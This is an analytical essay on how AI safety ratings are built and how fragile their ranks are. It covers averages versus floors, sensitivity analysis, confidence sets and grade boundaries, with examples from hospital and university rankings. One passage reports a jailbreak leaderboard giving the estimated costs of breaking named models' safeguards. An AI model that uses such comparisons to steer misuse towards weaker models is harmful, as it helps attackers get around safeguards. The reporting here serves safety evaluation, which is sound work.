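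The deduction affects far more hospitals than the cap. HFMA reports that, on 2024 data, the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, and the deduction would have lowered those of 459, or 16%. According to the Quality Reporting Center, the cap affected 15 of 3,203 hospitals when CMS applied it in 2026. Those 15 were about 4% of the hospitals that would otherwise have had five stars. A cap on the top grade affects only companies that would otherwise earn it, whereas a deduction changes the meaning of nearly every grade. From 2027, for example, a three-star hospital may be average all round, or a good one with poor safety results.

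Patients won't easily be able to tell which hospitals were capped. CMS planned no label for them on its public website, and a hospital has to compare its summary score with the published range for each star to work out whether it was capped. AAMC (2025), the association that represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, had suggested leaving the star ratings unchanged and flagging hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety, with a separate flag for hospitals that have no safety score. It preferred to let patients set their own weights. Patients would have learned more from the flags than from a missing star, and hospitals would have kept full credit for their performance on the other measures.

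AAMC also pointed out that most of the 459 hospitals had only two or three stars, so patients already had a warning in the overall rating. It doubted that taking away another star would lead to improvement when up to a quarter of hospitals could lose one every year. Other commenters wanted tougher rules, such as a limit of two stars. HFMA reports that CMS rejected these proposals because the other groups of measures also matter.

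America's Essential Hospitals (2025), which represents hospitals that treat many poor patients, objected to the trigger. The bottom quarter is a relative standard, so a hospital with stable results can lose a star because others improved, and a small difference near the cutoff can decide whether a hospital loses a star. The association asked for a fixed benchmark instead. It also argued that the rule would be unfair to its members because they treat sicker patients, who are more prone to infections whatever the hospital does. CMS responded to a similar concern about small and rural hospitals by saying that its data showed no strong link between the type of hospital and its safety performance.

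The association has an interest in weaker penalties, but it is right about the benchmark. If every hospital halved its infections, a quarter of those compared would still be penalised for being in the bottom quarter. The same rule would always penalise three of SaferAI's twelve developers. In risk treatment those would be xAI, Magic and Naver, while Cohere, which scored 12%, would not be penalised.

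The three-measure condition creates another gap. Of the 3,203 hospitals rated in 2026, 844, most of them small, had fewer than three safety measures and were therefore exempt. A hospital with one or two measures still gets a safety score that counts towards its average. One with none has its safety weight shared among the other groups, so it can get five stars with no evidence on safety. The AAMC thought it was a mistake to assume that patients would prefer a hospital without safety evidence to one that had lost its fifth star.

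Hospitals can't easily exploit this. According to the Quality Reporting Center, they generally can't choose which data CMS collects, and a measure is left out mainly when a hospital has too few cases. AI developers, however, choose much of what they disclose. If a safety index penalised only developers with evidence on three or more indicators in a domain, a developer with bad results could avoid the penalty by publishing evidence on only two. A rater who uses a floor therefore has to decide in advance how to handle missing evidence. For most indicators, the safest choice is to treat it as a failure to meet the floor.

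### Is AI safety a matter of the weakest link?

Minimum standards are easiest to justify when one weakness can undo everything else. The AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI argues this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard ranks models by how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to help with something it should refuse. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

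It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. An attack on Grok that worked in every area tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

The average cost across the four models is more than $7,000, but an attacker who can choose between models needs only $58, so the average is no guide to the danger. FAR.AI argues that people refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models available. Alongside the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists the attacks that any leading model should withstand. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use. A model that falls short is open to attacks that competitors can already stop, though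 meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

This is a strong argument for holding every developer to the same minimum, but it doesn't show that a rating should judge each developer by its own weakest domain. That depends on how the domains work together.

Some domains form a chain, since a company can't treat a risk it hasn't identified. Suppose one company identifies 80% of risks and treats 20% of those it identifies, while another manages 50% at each step. Both average 50%, but the first treats 16% of all risks and the second treats 25%. A geometric mean ranks them correctly because it always gives the same order as multiplying the scores. SaferAI's domains of identification, analysis and treatment roughly form such a chain, although its percentages are marks for written commitments, not success rates.

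Other precautions work in layers, so harm gets through only if every layer fails. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also filter its answers. If the two layers fail independently and stop 80% and 20% of attacks, 16% get through. If each stops 50%, 25% get through. The developer with uneven layers is safer, so a rule that marked it down for its weak layer would be wrong. The damage from separate harms, by contrast, adds up, because good protection against biological misuse does nothing for a teenager whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm.

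The Future of Life Institute's domains mix all of these. Poor information sharing is a real fault in a company, but it doesn't cancel excellent testing. Minimum standards make more sense for particular precautions whose absence could be disastrous than for all six domains. They may also need to apply within domains, because strengths can compensate for weaknesses there too. In SaferAI's ratings, a developer that scores 0% for involving internal auditors can make up for it with other governance provisions.

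### When floors mislead

Averaging four domain scores halves the typical error if the errors are independent and equally large. A floor lacks this advantage, because a single mistaken score can decide the result. Suppose a developer's true level is 3 points above the floor in each of four domains, and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer then has a 27% chance of scoring below the floor in any given domain, and a 72% chance of doing so in at least one. Adding more domains increases the chance of a false alarm.

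Where the floor is set matters just as much. In the capped column above, the floor of 10% affects only Microsoft and xAI. Raising it to 13% also affects Amazon, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, which has 12% for governance. The developers in fifth to ninth place then all tie at 15%. Risk management theory offers no reason to prefer 10% to 13%.

Safeguards are no easier to judge. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. FAR.AI avoids this problem by basing its standard on what competitors already do. The standard is therefore hard to dismiss as unrealistic, but it can't show whether the industry's best defences are good enough.

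Floors can also hide differences between developers when all of them fail. The Institute's highest grade for existential safety is a D+, so a floor of C would fail all nine developers. Judging each company by its lowest published letter would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral, although Meta's overall score is four times as high. Neither would gain anything from improving its testing until it had also improved on existential safety.

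A rating in which all nine companies fail may be exactly what a regulator needs, but a job applicant choosing between them would learn very little from it. A rater can serve both by publishing the average and separately listing which minimum standards each developer meets, much as AAMC proposed for hospitals.

### Counting wins between pairs of companies

A rater could try to avoid exchange rates altogether by counting each domain as one vote. Under pairwise majority, one company ranks above another if it scores higher in more domains. The rater has to decide which company is ahead in each domain, but not how much a point of governance is worth.

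With SaferAI's four domains, 14 of the 66 pairs of developers tie, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead each other in two domains each. An odd number of domains would prevent most ties. Merging the overlapping domains of risk identification and risk analysis would give these scores for three of the developers:

| Developer | Identification and analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
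| Meta | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 21.5 | 27 | 12 |
| G42 | 17.5 | 24 | 38 |

Meta beats Google DeepMind in two of the three domains, Google DeepMind beats G42 in two, and G42 beats Meta in two. Whichever company the rater puts first, another company beats it in two domains. Counting domain wins also ignores the size of the gaps, so Google DeepMind's leads of 4 and 3 points over G42 outweigh G42's lead of 26.

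In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of counting can fully solve this. His theorem covers any method that uses only the order of the companies in each domain. If there are at least three companies, no such method can always do all of the following:

- produce a consistent ranking, without circles, whatever the orders in the domains
- put one company above another if it is ahead in every domain
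- decide the order of two companies only from how the domains order those two
- avoid letting a single domain dictate the result

The three companies show why. Suppose the overall ranking must follow the first two domains whenever they agree on a pair. Both place Google DeepMind above G42, so the overall ranking must too. If it also places Meta above G42, it follows the first domain against the other two. If it doesn't, it must place Google DeepMind above Meta, which only the second domain, risk treatment, supports. Either way, one domain decides the order of a pair against the other two. Because the method may use only the domains' orderings of that pair, the same domain would still decide it wherever the other companies ranked. Arrow showed that a domain that can decide one pair in this way can decide every pair, and that the same reasoning works for any number of domains.

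The theorem doesn't apply to ratings that use more than the order of developers in each domain. SaferAI's average always gives a consistent ranking, and the order of two developers depends only on their own scores. This works only because the average treats points in different domains as comparable. Counting wins avoids that judgement but can produce circular rankings or ties. Averaging ranks avoids circular rankings, but a third company can change the order of two others.

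## Sensitivity analysis, uncertain ranks and grade boundaries

SaferAI's scores have so far put xAI in sixth, seventh, eighth, ninth and joint eleventh place, depending on the formula. Readers need to know which statements about such a table are reliable. A statement may be unreliable because the rater could reasonably have chosen other scales, weights or formulas, or because some of the scores may be wrong. More careful scoring reduces errors in the scores, but it can't settle whether to use an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

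### Testing a rating against its own choices

A sensitivity analysis recomputes a rating under other defensible choices to see which results survive. The usual procedure is:

1. List the choices behind the rating and, for each one, the options that a competent critic could defend.
2. Pick one option for each choice at random.
3. Recompute every company's score and rank.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report each company's rank interval, the range of ranks it takes. Analysts often leave out the most extreme 1% or 5%.
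5. Work out how much of the variation in ranks comes from each choice.

Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst needs random draws mainly for weights, which can take any value. If each choice has only a few options, the analyst can run every combination instead.

The last step uses Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. A choice's first-order index is the share of the variance in a company's rank that would disappear, on average, if the rater settled that choice. It is the same calculation as the *S* used earlier for indicators. It misses interactions, where one choice matters only in combination with another, so analysts also calculate a total index:

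*T* = E[V(*R* | all other choices)] / V(*R*)

Here *R* is the company's rank. The analyst fixes all the other choices, measures how much the rank still varies, and averages the result over all the ways of fixing them.

xAI's rank gives a small example with two choices: whether to divide each domain by the leader's score, and which mean to use. With the arithmetic mean, xAI comes eighth without the division and seventh with it. With the geometric mean it comes ninth either way. The first-order index is 0.82 for the mean and 0.09 for the division. The other 0.09 is an interaction, because dividing matters only under the arithmetic mean. The total indices, which include the interaction, are 0.91 and 0.18. A critic of xAI's position should therefore argue about the mean first.

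### University rankings under other formulas

The best-known analysis of this kind is by Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011), in *Rickety numbers*. They tested the 2008 editions of the Shanghai ranking and the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, list the options and reproduce the main figures. The simulations varied three choices:

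- which indicators to include, by dropping one at a time
- the weights, which could be the original ones, equal ones, ones from a statistical method called factor analysis, or the set that most favoured each university
- how to combine the indicators, by adding, by multiplying, or by a points system based on ranks

In the Shanghai ranking, 54 of 503 universities had a published rank outside the range that covered 99% of their simulated ranks, compared with 250 of 400 in the *Times* ranking. The strong correlations among the Shanghai indicators probably explain much of the difference. But 43 of those 54 Shanghai universities were in the top 100, where most readers look.

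A published rank can fall within its plausible range and still be imprecise, because that range can be very wide. The University of California, San Francisco was 18th in the Shanghai ranking but could have been anywhere from 6th to 100th. MIT was ninth in the *Times* ranking, with a plausible range from 4th to 35th, and only 13% of the simulations placed it ninth. Ranks at the very top were more stable, with Harvard in the Shanghai top five in every simulation.

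These ranges depend on the list of options. A 99% range covers a university's rank under 99% of the formulas the researchers tried, but that does not mean it has a 99% chance of containing the university's true rank. Someone who thinks multiplying indicators makes no sense for universities would remove that option and get different ranges.

Saisana and colleagues concluded that the rankings couldn't support claims about individual universities or countries, but that comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, were more robust. An earlier report, *Higher Education Rankings* (Saisana and D'Hombres, 2008), combined the indicators from both rankings for 88 leading universities and ran 130 scenarios. For about 50 of the 88, the ranks varied too much to be meaningful. The report recommended giving each university a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

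### Hospitals under random weights

Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, varied only the weights, but much more freely. They gave the 45 measures behind the American hospital star ratings random weights that added up to 1, then recalculated the scores of 2,700 hospitals. They did this 100,000 times and recorded which hospitals came in the top tenth in each run.

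Almost half the hospitals (47.7%) were in the top tenth in at least one simulation. Only 9.0% were there in at least half of the simulations, and Pollock and colleagues call this reliable excellence. That group included 207 of the 335 five-star hospitals (61.8%), 34 four-star hospitals and three with three stars.

The 47.7% is not very informative because it counts even a hospital that reaches the top tenth once in 100,000 simulations, which is hardly a contender. The figure can also only grow as the researchers add simulations. The 9.0% is much more solid, since the number of reliably excellent hospitals stayed between 237 and 245 whether the researchers ran 1,000 simulations or 500,000. It does depend on the cutoff, and 18.8% of hospitals qualified when the standard was the top fifth.

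The 61.8% is also less serious than it looks, because the top tenth contains only 270 hospitals, so the 335 with five stars could never all be in it at once. The result still shows that many five-star hospitals depend on the official weights for their place among the very best. One reason is that no hospital was in the top tenth on even half of the measures, and the typical hospital was in the top tenth on three.

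Random weights also favour some groups of measures over others, because drawing a weight for each measure separately gives the most influence to the group with the most measures. The eight safety measures carry 22% of the official weight, but only about 18% on average under random weights.

### What survives in SaferAI's table

Benito and Romera proposed making random changes around a ranking's existing weights instead of drawing weights at random. The next table shows how much the choice of formula and weights affects the ranks. Its first column gives the ranks from six formulas used earlier: the plain average, the four relative scales and the geometric mean. The other two columns start from the plain average of SaferAI's scores and change only the domain weights. One limits each domain to between 15% and 35% of the total, while any weights are allowed in the other, including 100% for one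 domain. With only four domains, we can calculate the highest and lowest possible ranks exactly, without simulation. Tied companies share the higher place.

| Developer | Six formulas | Weights of 15–35% | Any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| G42 | 3 | 3–4 | 2–6 |
| Meta | 4 | 3–6 | 2–9 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4–6 | 3–10 |
| Microsoft | 6–8 | 4–8 | 3–10 |
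| Amazon | 6–7 | 6–8 | 5–9 |
| xAI | 6–9 | 6–9 | 3–12 |
| NVIDIA | 8–9 | 8–9 | 4–10 |
| Magic | 10 | 10–11 | 8–12 |
| Naver | 11 | 10–11 | 7–12 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 9–12 |

A rater who wanted to look reliable could publish the first column, in which G42, Meta and Google DeepMind seem settled in third, fourth and fifth place. A company unhappy with its score could commission the analysis in the last column and announce that xAI might rank anywhere from third to last. Both would be reporting correct calculations. The middle column is the most useful of the three, but risk management theory provides no basis for limiting weights to between 15% and 35%.

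Anthropic or OpenAI ranks first under any formula in which a higher domain score never lowers the total. Anthropic matches or beats every company except OpenAI and Meta in all four domains, and OpenAI beats every company except Anthropic and G42 in all four. Every other company therefore ties with or trails at least one of the two.

The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two is nearly as strong. If the other three domains shared the remaining weight equally, Meta would pass Anthropic only if risk analysis counted for more than 76% of the total, and G42 would pass OpenAI only if governance counted for more than 81%. But the order of the top two depends on the weights, since OpenAI leads whenever governance counts for less than about 19%.

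Magic, Naver and Cohere take the last three places under all six formulas and all the moderate weights, but judging each company by its weakest domain puts xAI level with Cohere at the bottom. Among the companies in the middle, a difference of one or two places means very little.

The best protection against a slanted analysis is to fix the list of options before calculating any scores, and to let other people run their own analyses. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge scored AI companies' safety policies against 42 recommended practices, it published the spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores and see the effect on the totals.

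### Errors in the scores

All the ranks above assume that SaferAI's marks are correct. If all 65 criteria counted equally, which is only roughly true, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add almost 0.4 points to a company's total. Two such changes could reverse the order of Microsoft and Amazon, and three could reverse that of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues have published two versions of their table, which differ by one point on each of four governance scores. Microsoft scores 25% and Amazon 21% on governance in the version used here, but 24% and 22% in the other, where their averages tie.

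Scoring errors change the ranking only when they affect companies differently. One SaferAI researcher did the first scoring of three domains for all twelve companies, and another did governance. If the governance scorer was stricter, every company's governance score would be lower, but the ranking by plain average would be the same. A scorer who misreads one company's framework can change that company's rank.

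SaferAI's researchers revised the scores "until disagreements were minimal". This probably made the scores more accurate, but readers can't tell from the agreement reached through discussion how far apart the scorers were initially. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoided this problem by measuring its two scorers' agreement before they conferred.

The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers don't all grade every domain, so domains with fewer reviewers have less reliable averages, and some reviewers have more influence than others. If *m* people grade a domain, each of their grades counts for 1/(6*m*) of a company's overall score, which is 5.6% with three graders and 2.4% with seven.

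Third, differences in reviewer strictness can distort comparisons between domains. The Institute reports that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain. If the reviewers who graded it happen to be strict, that explains part of the low result, but the grades are so low that strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't measure any of this. A published score of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave a B, a C and a D. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about companies that fund or employ their colleagues, and with only seven named experts, even anonymous grades might be traceable. The Institute could avoid that problem by publishing only the number of reviewers in each domain and how far apart their grades typically were.

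### Confidence sets for ranks

Statisticians have warned about uncertain ranks for decades. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined British schools and health services and argued that nobody should publish such comparisons without showing the uncertainty. One example compared exam results at a sample of 75 schools and colleges, adjusted for students' earlier exam results. About two thirds of all possible pairs were too close to separate.

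They concluded that a ranking can be used for screening, to identify a few institutions at the extremes that deserve a closer look, but not to judge each institution.

They also found that more accurate estimates can make ranks less certain. They compared teenage conception rates across Scottish health boards using a model that pulls unreliable figures towards the average. This made the estimate for each board more accurate, but it also brought the estimates closer together, so the boards' order became harder to determine.

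Two companies' scores should be compared by testing the difference between them. Treating overlapping error bars as a tie is too cautious. If the two scores have independent errors of the same size, a gap of 2.8 standard errors (the typical size of the error in each score) is enough to show a real difference, but their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9.

Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm turned this idea into confidence sets for ranks. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *csranks* and provide free software. To find the set for one company, the analyst compares it with each of the others, using a margin wide enough to give a 95% probability that all the comparisons are correct. If *a* of the *p* companies are clearly better and *b* are clearly worse, the company's rank lies between *a* + 1 and *p* − *b*.

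Their example is the 2018 PISA mathematics test, which the OECD gave to samples of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th of 37 countries, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could belong in the top five, but Colombia's last place was practically certain.

We can do the same for the AI Safety Index if we assume that each grade typically differs from the expert consensus by 0.6, the distance from a C- to a C+, and that these errors are independent. We also assume that all seven reviewers graded every domain, although they actually graded fewer. Each overall score then averages 42 grades, so its standard error is 0.6/√42, or 0.09, and the standard error of the difference between two companies is 0.13. Because each company faces eight comparisons at once, the margin is about 2.7 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, so two companies' scores need to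 be about 0.35 apart.

| Developer | Score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 5–7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 7–9 |

Each row is 95% reliable on its own. For all nine to be jointly 95% reliable, the margin has to grow to about 0.41, so Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI no longer exceeds it. The lead is also smaller than the margin if only three reviewers graded each domain, which raises the margin for a single company to about 0.54. A halo effect in the reviewers' grades would correlate the errors and widen the margins further.

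The 0.6 is a guess, and the Institute could replace it with a real figure in an afternoon. Whether each domain has three reviewers or seven, Meta's place behind the top three looks secure, but the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is highly uncertain.

PISA tests thousands of students and can estimate its error from the spread of their answers. An AI rating has only a handful of reviewers, whom the rater chose for their expertise rather than at random. Its confidence sets therefore show only how much the ranking might change with another panel of similar experts. They don't account for a mistake that all such experts would make, such as believing the same misleading company report.

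### How a small change moves a letter

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition of its Index. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI scored 2.28, below the 2.3 boundary for a C+, so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but it kept its C.

A single reviewer could have caused the change. If four people graded one of OpenAI's domains and one of them had given a B- instead of a B, the overall score would have fallen by 0.0125, possibly from 2.31 to just under 2.3. Under the error assumed above, a company whose true level was 2.31 would score below 2.3 about 46% of the time.

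Cases like OpenAI's are common. In the 2026 edition, five of the nine companies are within 0.05 of a grade boundary. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B- and xAI is 0.05 short of a D-. Google DeepMind is 0.01 above the bottom of the C range, and Meta is 0.02 above the bottom of the D+ range.

The rounding rule matters even more than these small gaps. If the Institute gave each company the nearest grade instead of rounding down, six of the nine grades would change:

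| Developer | Score | Rounded down (published) | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If the Future of Life Institute had not rounded grades down, OpenAI would have had a C+ in both editions, only one company would have failed instead of three, and eWeek could not have run its headline that no major lab had topped a C+. Rounding down is defensible because it guarantees that a company with a C+ has earned at least 2.3. But few readers will know which rule the Institute uses. Its web page for the Winter 2025 edition gives numbers only for whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, so readers can't tell from the page where a C+ begins.

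Fewer grades would mean fewer boundaries, but each would matter more. With whole letters only, OpenAI would have kept its C in 2026, but Google DeepMind would have been 0.01 away from a D.

### Fixed boundaries, clusters and bands

With fixed boundaries, a company knows in advance what score it needs, and no competitor can change that score. This is a great advantage, but two nearly identical companies can get different grades.

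The American hospital ratings avoid some of this by clustering. According to Pollock and colleagues, a method called *k*-means sets the boundaries between star ratings. The rater chooses the number of groups, and the method divides the hospitals so that each group's scores are as close as possible to their average. Boundaries therefore tend to fall in gaps between scores.

With three groups, the method would put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top of the 2026 Index, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the middle, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral at the bottom. This grouping looks sensible, but each developer's group depends on the other developers' scores. If Anthropic improved to 3.5 and nobody else changed, Anthropic would form its own group, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would become the middle group, and Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would drop to the bottom one. One developer's improvement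 can move all the boundaries because only nine developers are rated, whereas one hospital's improvement among thousands hardly moves them. Clustering also produces as many groups as the rater asks for, even if the scores are evenly spaced.

The number of groups the evidence can separate is a better guide to how many grades to use. *Nondeterministic ranking of university departments* (Bonaccorsi, 2016) used a national research assessment to test whether differences between Italian departments could be due to chance. The departments usually fell into only four to six distinct groups. By comparison, the AI Safety Index has 13 possible grades for nine companies.

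Even well-chosen groups can't be completely separate. In the confidence sets above, Z.ai can't be separated from xAI, nor xAI from Mistral, but Z.ai is clearly ahead of Mistral. Any grouping of the three must therefore either split a pair that the evidence can't separate or put Z.ai and Mistral together. Overlapping bands deal with this by giving each company every grade that is consistent with its score and likely error. If the rater allowed 0.1 either way, OpenAI's band would have been C to C+ in both editions, and the 0.03 would have made no difference. A small change in score can still alter a band, but it does so by adding or removing a possible grade, so the reader sees a smaller change than if a single grade were replaced by another.

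However, bands are harder to report and act on than single grades. Suppose a government buys AI only from companies with at least a C. Google DeepMind's band would run from C- to C, so the government would have to decide in advance whether the whole band must meet the standard or only the top of it. Requiring the whole band makes sense if buying from an unsafe company would be a worse mistake than excluding a safe one. Otherwise, it makes sense to accept the top.

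## Comparing one edition with the next

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, from a C+ to a C, after the Future of Life Institute added two indicators and a new reviewer to the previous edition's method. Either addition could have caused the drop, though most readers would take it as a sign that the company had become slightly less safe.

A company's score can change between editions even if its practices stay the same. The rater may add or drop indicators, raise the standard for a given mark, collect evidence differently or bring in new scorers. On a relative scale, the score also depends on which other companies are rated that year. Industry averages also fall when weak companies join or strong ones leave.

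### Why the Transparency Index went from 37 to 58 to 41

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The index team announced the latest result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and mentioned only briefly that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), presents the result simply as a trend, in which transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year".

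The 2024 rise in the average score was mostly real, though it depended on a change of method. In 2023 the index team searched for public information. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators and standards but asked companies to submit reports (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). Information that companies first published through this process added 14.2 points to the average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 to 75 for the same model. The new information is public, so these companies did become more transparent. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, and some of the remaining rise may come from documents that the team's search missed in 2023.

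The 2025 drop is harder to interpret because the team changed the rubric, the companies it rated and, for some companies, how it gathered evidence. We can remove the effect of the changing group by following the same companies from year to year.

| Companies included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in that year's edition | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The six in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |
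| The nine in both 2024 and 2025 | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The average fell by 17 points overall, but by 6 for the nine companies in both editions. The other 11 points come from the change in which companies were rated. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

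A change in who writes the reports can also affect the comparison. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to compile the reports on Anthropic and Mistral. Across the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25. Wan and colleagues checked whether the companies that wrote reports were simply more open, using six indicators that depend on material a company must already have published, such as its terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators and the others 3.5. They do seem to be more open, but not by enough to explain a twofold gap in overall scores, so writing a report probably raises a company's score too.

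The fall of 1.9 points among the seven companies that kept writing reports is still a poor summary of the changes. Five of them lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The figure also excludes Mistral, which fell the most, from 55 to 18, and declining to write a report may itself be a sign of growing secrecy.

### Real withdrawals and a rewritten rubric

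Some companies clearly did disclose less, in ways that no change of rubric can explain. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its new model, and instead referred to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which had been Microsoft Azure. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many, and it published no technical report for Llama 4.

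The index rates each company on its current flagship, so comparing editions can mean comparing different models. Wan and colleagues list Mistral as a regression because its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not. That regression reflects both which model the index rated and how open Mistral was. The lost information still matters to someone about to use the new model, whatever the reason for the loss.

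Meanwhile, the team had rewritten most of the rubric. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. For example, the team now asks for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. It also gave companies example answers for the first time, and IBM followed the format of those examples almost throughout. We therefore can't assume that the new rubric lowered scores overall.

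IBM's lead over Meta grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 in 2025. A rubric that lowered every company's score by the same amount would not have changed that gap, so either the two companies' practices diverged or the new indicators happened to suit IBM. Meta's withdrawals show that at least part of the wider gap reflects a real change in practice.

Nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the 6-point fall among the nine companies comes from changes to the rubric. The companies might have become slightly more open while the rubric got harder, or much less open while it got easier. Comparing scores on only the nine unchanged indicators would avoid the problem, but nine indicators are too few to represent the index, and those that needed no updating may not be typical.

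### Splitting the change into practice and rubric

The remedy is to score the new evidence twice, once under each rubric. If *S*(*E*, *R*) is a company's score for evidence *E* under rubric *R*, the published change splits into two parts:

*S*(new *E*, new *R*) − *S*(old *E*, old *R*) = [*S*(new *E*, old *R*) − *S*(old *E*, old *R*)] + [*S*(new *E*, new *R*) − *S*(new *E*, old *R*)]

The first bracket is the practice part, in which only the evidence changes. The second is the rubric part. Here are the scores of an invented company:

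| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's evidence | 60 | 45 |
| This year's evidence | 66 | 48 |

Suppose a company improves by 6 points, but switching to a new rubric lowers its score by 18. The rater publishes 60 one year and 48 the next, and a journalist reports a fall of 12 points.

Using the other corner of the table, last year's evidence scored under the new rubric, gives a slightly different split. Under the new rubric the company gained only 3 points, from 45 to 48, and the change of rubric lowered its score by 15. The two splits differ because half of the improvement was in things that the new rubric no longer rewards. A rater can publish both splits, or average them to get a gain of 4.5 and a loss of 16.5. But last year's evidence often can't be scored under new indicators because nobody collected the information at the time, so scoring this year's evidence under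 the old rubric is more practical.

The practice part is only as reliable as the evidence. If a company wrote its own report last year and left the rater to write it this year, some of the difference caused by the change of author will look like a change in practice.

Fully double scoring the Transparency Index would have meant marking the nine returning companies on up to 91 old indicators. This would have added up to 819 marks to the 1,300 the team gave, for an edition that already took a year. Marking the companies on a random third of the old indicators would have added about 270 marks and still given a reasonable estimate of the average change.

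### Overlap editions, frozen scales and version numbers

An edition scored under both rubrics, called an overlap edition, lets the rater link the old scores to the new ones. Suppose the invented company scores 52 under the new rubric the following year, up from 48. Adding that gain of 4 to its 66 under the old rubric gives 70, so the linked series is 60, 66, 70, while the published scores are 60, 48, 52. Linking assumes that a point is worth the same under both rubrics, which becomes less believable with every revision, so the rater should also mark the change of rubric on any chart.

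Raters that use relative scales also need to freeze their reference values, keeping the limits or averages from a base year instead of recalculating them. In SaferAI's table, scores for risk analysis run from 5 to 28%, and Meta's 27% converts to 0.96 under min-max scaling. If OpenAI raised its 28% to 40% and SaferAI recalculated the scale, Meta would drop to 0.63 even though its framework hadn't changed. With the limits frozen at 5 and 28%, Meta would stay at 0.96 and OpenAI would get 1.52. A score above 1 looks odd, but capping it at 1 would hide OpenAI's progress.

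An expert panel's standards can also change between editions. The Future of Life Institute has no fixed weights to apply to both editions, but it could ask reviewers to regrade a few of the previous edition's evidence sheets alongside the new ones. If they gave the same evidence lower grades than before, the panel would have become stricter.

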